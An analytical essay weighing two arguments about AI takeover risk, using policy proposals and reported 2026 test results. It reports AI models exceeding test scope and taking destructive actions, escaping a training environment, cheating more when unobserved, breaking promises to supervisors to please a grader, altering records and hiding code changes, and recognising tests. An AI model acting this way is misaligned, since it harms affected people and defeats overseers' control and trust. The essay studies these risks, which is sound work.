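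A limit on growth doesn't stop anyone from eventually building a superintelligence, but it makes developers take smaller steps, so they are more likely to first build systems that are dangerous only if deployed.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build a superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But they write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

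Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text that has N pieces, its average loss and its perplexity are

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one eighth lowers the perplexity to 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

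For anyone worried about the takeover claim, this measure has the advantage that developers can calculate it during pre-training. A company that reached the limit could therefore stop while the system could still affect almost nothing.

The disadvantage of limiting perplexity is that pre-training is only part of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do after reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would also let developers do as much reinforcement learning as they liked.

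In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies were obeying it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They do say the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

This kind of limit has some support among the people who build the models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that responds to them, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own. A later limit could refer to CAISI's findings.

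### Limits on training and research

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Representative Don Beyer, now a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a stricter bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

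Neither ban is easy to apply as it stands, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes limiting the amount of computation instead. It is the most detailed attempt to turn the sufficiency argument into policy.

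The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. GPT-4's training run used about twenty times the upper limit, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement makes exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

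To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and put inspectors in data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster wouldn't be much use for a banned run.

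The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would check on them by conducting interviews, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look at the methods in approved training runs, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of banned research.

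Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous system. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control the use of chips for running models as well as training them, which would be much more intrusive. Developers already use unreleased models to help train their successors, so an agreement that began in 2027 might need some of these extra controls from the start.

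### Would a halt only delay a superintelligence?

The sufficiency argument itself gives a reason to object to most halts. If the replacement claim is true, a ban that covers only the leading developers changes only who builds a superintelligence and when. Scher and colleagues agree, and estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. Their team at MIRI likewise warns in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a comment on an American bill, that restraining developers inside the United States isn't enough.

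A halt that covered only hardware would also become less effective over time, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After three years, training an equally capable model would take one twenty-seventh as many operations, and the 16 hidden chips could finish in about ten weeks a run that would have taken them five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself. A halt that covered only research would fail too, because developers could still train larger models with the methods they already had.

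They accept the objection and design the agreement around it. The agreement therefore covers both chips and research, and would have the coalition use export controls, sanctions and, if those failed, stronger measures against countries that stayed outside. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They also argue that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they would prepare for one lasting decades. The pause could end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed on methods that would work for a superintelligence.

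This is a good answer to the claim that no halt could work, but the agreement leaves the chips in existence, so a government that broke away could quickly start a large training run. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of somebody else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. They also admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet.

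Some critics worry more about the agreement succeeding, since governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues agree that this could happen, but think the danger is greater if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence and a handful of people end up controlling it.

### The case for less than a halt

People who favour rules on release and safeguards inside companies can still believe that AI is dangerous. They can think that the next few generations of models will be dangerous mainly when people give them access, and that developers can learn from those models how to make later ones safe. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act partly because it would leave the technical standards out of the law, so they could change as people learned more.

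Safeguards inside a company can also make it harder for an AI to take over from inside the laboratory, which a rule on release can't do. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring software would have raised an alert before the break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for this. If better safeguards keep up with better models, AI would continue to benefit medicine and science without a worldwide system of inspection.

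Scher and colleagues doubt that safeguards will keep up. They object to licensing in particular because regulators, like companies, don't know how to align advanced AI. An evaluator who can't tell a trustworthy model from one pretending to be trustworthy can still refuse permission, but has no good way to decide when to grant it. This seems to me the strongest argument against relying on approval, because it applies even if nothing dangerous happens until deployment.

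In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and use it to help with alignment research, while finding ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. Scher and colleagues think a plan like this might work if companies became much more cautious, but they wouldn't rely on it. Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust.

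The two approaches overlap at the beginning. Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries. A government could therefore put evaluators inside companies now without deciding which argument is right. But if the takeover claim is true, the government would also have to limit training before any system had failed badly enough to convince everyone.

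## Which observations would tell the two arguments apart

Governments would like to know which argument is right before anyone builds a superintelligence, so for now the evidence has to come from weaker systems. The main question is whether the first AI takeover, if there is one, would depend on someone deciding to deploy the system. An observation helps answer it only if its probability differs depending on whether the incentive argument or the sufficiency argument is right.

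The size of the difference determines how far anyone should change their mind:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation, if the sufficiency argument is right) / P(observation, if the incentive argument is right)

Suppose, for illustration, that the observation has a 60% probability if the sufficiency argument is right and a 30% probability if the other argument is right. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who started with even odds should now favour the sufficiency argument by two to one. If the observation fails to appear, the ratio is 40% to 70%, and the odds for the sufficiency argument become four to seven. If seeing an observation would support an argument, not seeing it must count against that argument, at least a little.

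These odds compare the two arguments only with each other. If aligning a superintelligence turns out to be easy, both are wrong, whatever the odds. Two observations, each with a ratio of 2, would give odds of four to one only if they were independent, and much of the evidence from 2026 comes from two companies running similar tests.

People who accept each argument should expect roughly the following:

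| Observation | If the incentive argument is right | If the sufficiency argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Where serious harm starts | Mostly after somebody gives a system real work | Increasingly in training and testing |
| Containment as ability rises | Holds long enough for developers to choose | Falls behind |
| Developers holding back systems they know to be misaligned | Rare or brief if the system is useful | Could be short or long, with little effect on the outcome |
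| Followers, once leaders stop | Probably catch up, which adds to the pressure to deploy | Catch up within a few years |
| Misaligned behaviour in more capable models | Hidden until deployment | Hidden until the system expects to win |

### Where the harm starts

The worst known incidents of 2026 happened in tests. The British government's AI Security Institute found another case when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

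This favours the sufficiency argument, but only slightly. The tests told models to attack computers and left out the safeguards that customers get, so incidents would probably appear in tests first even if deployment were the main danger. Developers have also searched hardest for incidents in tests. After its first disclosures, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, including red-team runs, evaluations and training environments, and found nothing else as serious as its four known incidents. That search can't show whether similar incidents happen more or less often with customers.

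Carlsmith counts internal use as deployment, so a disaster caused by a model that a company's own staff were using would support his argument even if the company had never released the model. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from use outside the company to be unlikely compared with harm from use inside it. If that is right, sorting incidents by whether they happened before or after release would overstate the support for the sufficiency argument.

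A serious incident in an ordinary training run would be much stronger evidence if the usual safeguards were on, the model had no instructions to attack anything, and staff had not yet begun to use it.

### Whether containment keeps pace

Repeating METR's assessment from early 2026 would be a useful test. At that time, agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not defend them. If a repeat found that agents could defend such deployments despite the security improvements since July, that would favour the sufficiency argument. If the agents had become much more capable but could still do no more than start small deployments they couldn't defend, that would favour the incentive argument.

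The escape from OpenAI's training environment in September, when a kill switch failed, suggests that containment is falling behind. Some of Anthropic's results are more encouraging, though they come from tests against attacks it already knew about. Its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents, and the safeguards on Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied most closely.

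An escape is also weaker evidence when someone's mistake made it possible. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been offline, as it intended. A mistaken setting shows that developers are careless, but it doesn't show that a capable system can defeat careful ones. But the takeover claim is about real laboratories, so mistakes count if developers keep making them.

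### Whether developers hold systems back

Developers have released models they knew were mildly misaligned. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal workings indicated it knew these actions were wrong. Anthropic still rated the overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and launched the model. It also released Mythos 5.1, although that model had done slightly worse than one of the company's Opus models in an automated audit.

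All this barely favors one argument over the other. It fits Carlsmith's account, in which useful systems with tolerable faults reach users, but someone who accepts the sufficiency argument would also expect companies to sell such systems.

A more informative observation would be a developer finding clear signs of severe misalignment in a profitable system and keeping it out of use for a year while competitors went ahead. Suppose this has a 20% probability if the incentive argument is right and 40% if the sufficiency argument is right. Seeing it would then double the odds of the sufficiency argument, the more alarming of the two, against the incentive argument. People could still reasonably feel safer, because developers would have shown that they can resist the temptation to deploy, which can lower the total danger.

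The closest cases so far fall well short of this. OpenAI locked away the research models behind the Hugging Face incident, but it had never meant to sell them. Its first halt to training lasted two weeks for most runs.

### Whether followers catch up

No leading developer has stopped for long enough to show whether others would overtake it. Followers have recently been a few months behind. A follower four months behind would catch up with a stopped leader in four months if it kept up its pace, or in eight if it had relied on copying the leader and now progressed at half the speed. If followers stalled for several years without catching up, that would be strong evidence against the replacement claim.

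Even a clear result would not settle the takeover claim, because a dozen companies could build superintelligences that did no harm until someone deployed them.

### Rarer or better hidden?

By several published measures, more capable models misbehave less. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. In the company's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

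A model that misbehaves less often may not be safer. Mythos Preview did bad things less often but was capable of worse. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for the model, reports that the company considered it both its best-aligned model and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

The improvement may also be partly an illusion, because models increasingly recognise tests. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, because the model had remarked too often that it was in a test for Anthropic to trust the results (quoted in Willison, 2025). The newer models in the recreated Mythos 5 incident did harm only after stating that their environment was a simulation. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

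By November 2026, awareness of being tested was affecting more of what models did. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audits, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little idea of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour.

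A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives some idea. The models worked on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, an extra line at the start told them that the environment was part of a benchmark for measuring agents' behaviour. They cheated this often:

| Model | Without the extra line | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
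| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model cheats nearly eight times as often as the newer one with the line, but less than twice as often without it. So on this task, misbehaviour became rarer but depended more on whether the model thought anyone was checking. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

### What a model thinks its grader wants

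A model can behave well because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has learned what earns a reward. The two look identical as long as developers reward what they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the automatic grader scoring its work prefers a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses the style, then

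gap = R(grader prefers it, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership prefers it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For many results, the researchers use log-odds instead of plain rates so that changes near 0% and 100% stay visible. They used training because a capable model might suspect a test if it read about the grader's preferences in its instructions.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from successive points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. Their preferences between users and leadership changed much less, which suggests that the models weren't just becoming more responsive to everyone.

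The team then tried something less trivial than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

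If developers had tested both versions in a setting where the models expected honesty to earn the reward, the later version would have looked more honest. But it lied more than the earlier one when it expected lying to earn the reward. This is probably the clearest demonstration so far that lower rates of misbehaviour can accompany worse alignment.

This evidence covers only one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so it doesn't show that released models behave this way. Training that encourages cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

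A possible explanation is that wanting a high score from the grader helps on almost any task, whereas most other habits help on only a few. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to become dominant, even if it starts rare. Developers keep making training more varied, so if real training works like the toy model, reward-seeking should increase.

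None of this helps much to distinguish the incentive argument from the sufficiency argument. A model that gives its graders the answers they want is very likely to be deployed, as Carlsmith and Cotra feared, but hidden misalignment is just as much a part of Yudkowsky's case. It would be more useful to know under what conditions such a model would misbehave. If models behaved well in every test and misbehaved only once they had users, money and access, that would favour the incentive argument. If they hid their aims and then acted on them from inside the laboratory, that would favour the sufficiency argument.

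### Why calm is weak evidence

Yudkowsky doubts that weaker systems will show the problems that matter most. He gives his reasons in points 12 to 14 of *AGI Ruin*.

Point 12 is that a much more intelligent system has new options in what it can do and how it can think. Some problems may therefore never appear in weaker systems, and others may come back after a first fix.

According to point 13, many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence won't arise naturally while systems are still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky concedes that researchers could deliberately produce such problems early. For this to work, they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked on an actual superintelligence. He thinks this "sounds possibly kinda hard".

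Point 14 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" is about a system that could kill and replace its programmers. The system can't seriously consider doing so until it expects to succeed, and by then it is already dangerous. Researchers could set up a similar situation for a weaker system and train the behaviour away, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce a patch that would fail in a superintelligence. He adds that the programmers would also be in a situation new to them, so their methods might fail.

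Researchers already produce some problems on purpose. For example, Anthropic built scenarios in which models resorted to blackmail, and has since made substantial progress on those. But when researchers explored other simulated workplaces, they found agents altering records, hiding a change to some code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. Point 12 would lead you to expect this, but so would the fact that the researchers were looking in new places.

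The *Risk Report* is more optimistic about what earlier models can show. Anthropic cites its experience with them as one reason to think that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its current models, but admits that models' tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Its experience with Mythos 5 is not reassuring on this point, since audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the company later found.

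If Yudkowsky is right, people can learn little about a superintelligence from a period in which no weaker system attempts a takeover. Suppose the chance of a year without an attempt is 90% if a superintelligence would take over and 99% if it wouldn't. Someone who began with a 50% belief that it would take over would still be at about 48% after one such year. Ten such years would bring them down to about 28%, but only if each year were independent evidence, which it wouldn't be.

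A long period without serious harm from AI would weaken the incentive argument more than Yudkowsky's. Carlsmith's premises are about systems well short of superintelligence, and one premise is that deployed systems will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. If companies used millions of capable agents for a decade without any damage of this kind, he would have to lower his estimate. Yudkowsky could reply that nobody had yet built a system capable enough to be dangerous.

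### The charge that nobody can test it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to that reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They think a theory that predicts nothing about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", and that Yudkowsky and Soares have offered such a theory. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an actual superintelligence.

Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that weren't in the models' training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a friendly manner is weak evidence about a model's goals, because developers train models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say the same of anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but that is implausible without some specific reason to think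 so.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because people have plenty of experience with colleagues and with what happens after they eat cookies, but nobody has seen how a friendly model behaves once it no longer depends on anyone's approval. The o3 experiment also gives a specific reason to suspect models of pursuing rewards, though not of pursuing everyone's death.

Barnett and colleagues have a better case when they criticise how Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models as just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues argue that these are very human faults, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow in the supplement that AIs might never do anything unmistakably alarming while they are still weak enough to be safe, so good and bad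 behaviour can both seem to support their view.

They could treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence without inconsistency, but only if the bad behaviour was unlikely in advance. For example, it might have had a 10% chance of appearing if they were right and a 1% chance if they were wrong. Seeing it would then multiply the odds that they were right by ten, while not seeing it would reduce those odds by only about a tenth. But if their theory strongly predicts bad behaviour in today's models, they should have been prepared to lose a good deal of confidence if the models had behaved well.

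Most of the argument's premises can be tested separately, which is the best answer to the charge. Different evidence bears on each of the three questions Kraus raised about the book. A long halt by a leading developer would test the replacement claim. Researchers can repeat experiments like the one on o3 with each new model to see whether training is producing the intended goals.

The takeover claim is harder to test. Researchers could have a capable model try to escape a sealed environment guarded by weaker models and people with less expertise, then widen the difference in ability and see how quickly the guards start to lose. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long stage in which it can sometimes resist control but can't take over, much as Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. If they are right, researchers will have time for many such tests.

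No test of this kind can show what a system will do when it first has a real chance of winning, so the charge is fair about that last step. But it applies equally to the claim that a superintelligence would be safe. Barnett and colleagues point out that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as developers released them, noticed problems and fixed them. None of those models could have taken over the world, so their good behaviour is limited evidence about one that could. Evidence like this seems too weak to justify 90% confidence in either catastrophe or safety.

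### Evidence that fits both arguments

Some of the facts people cite most often in this debate, such as strong commercial pressure, do not help distinguish the two arguments. Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to deploy dangerous systems, as Carlsmith argues, and a reason to build them, as the sufficiency argument requires. If it has a 95% probability under each argument, the likelihood ratio is 1. In November Anthropic offered Fable 5.2 to all users at a lower price than its predecessor, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The lower price is good evidence of competition, but it does not change the relative odds of the two arguments.

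Rapid progress in AI doesn't help tell the two arguments apart either, because both are based on the assumption that AI will become much more capable. The fact that no AI has taken over so far doesn't help, because nobody has built a superintelligence and Carlsmith's estimate covered the years up to 2070.

Models' growing ability to recognise tests is worrying under both arguments, because it would help a misaligned system whether it was trying to get deployed or waiting for a chance to act from inside the laboratory.
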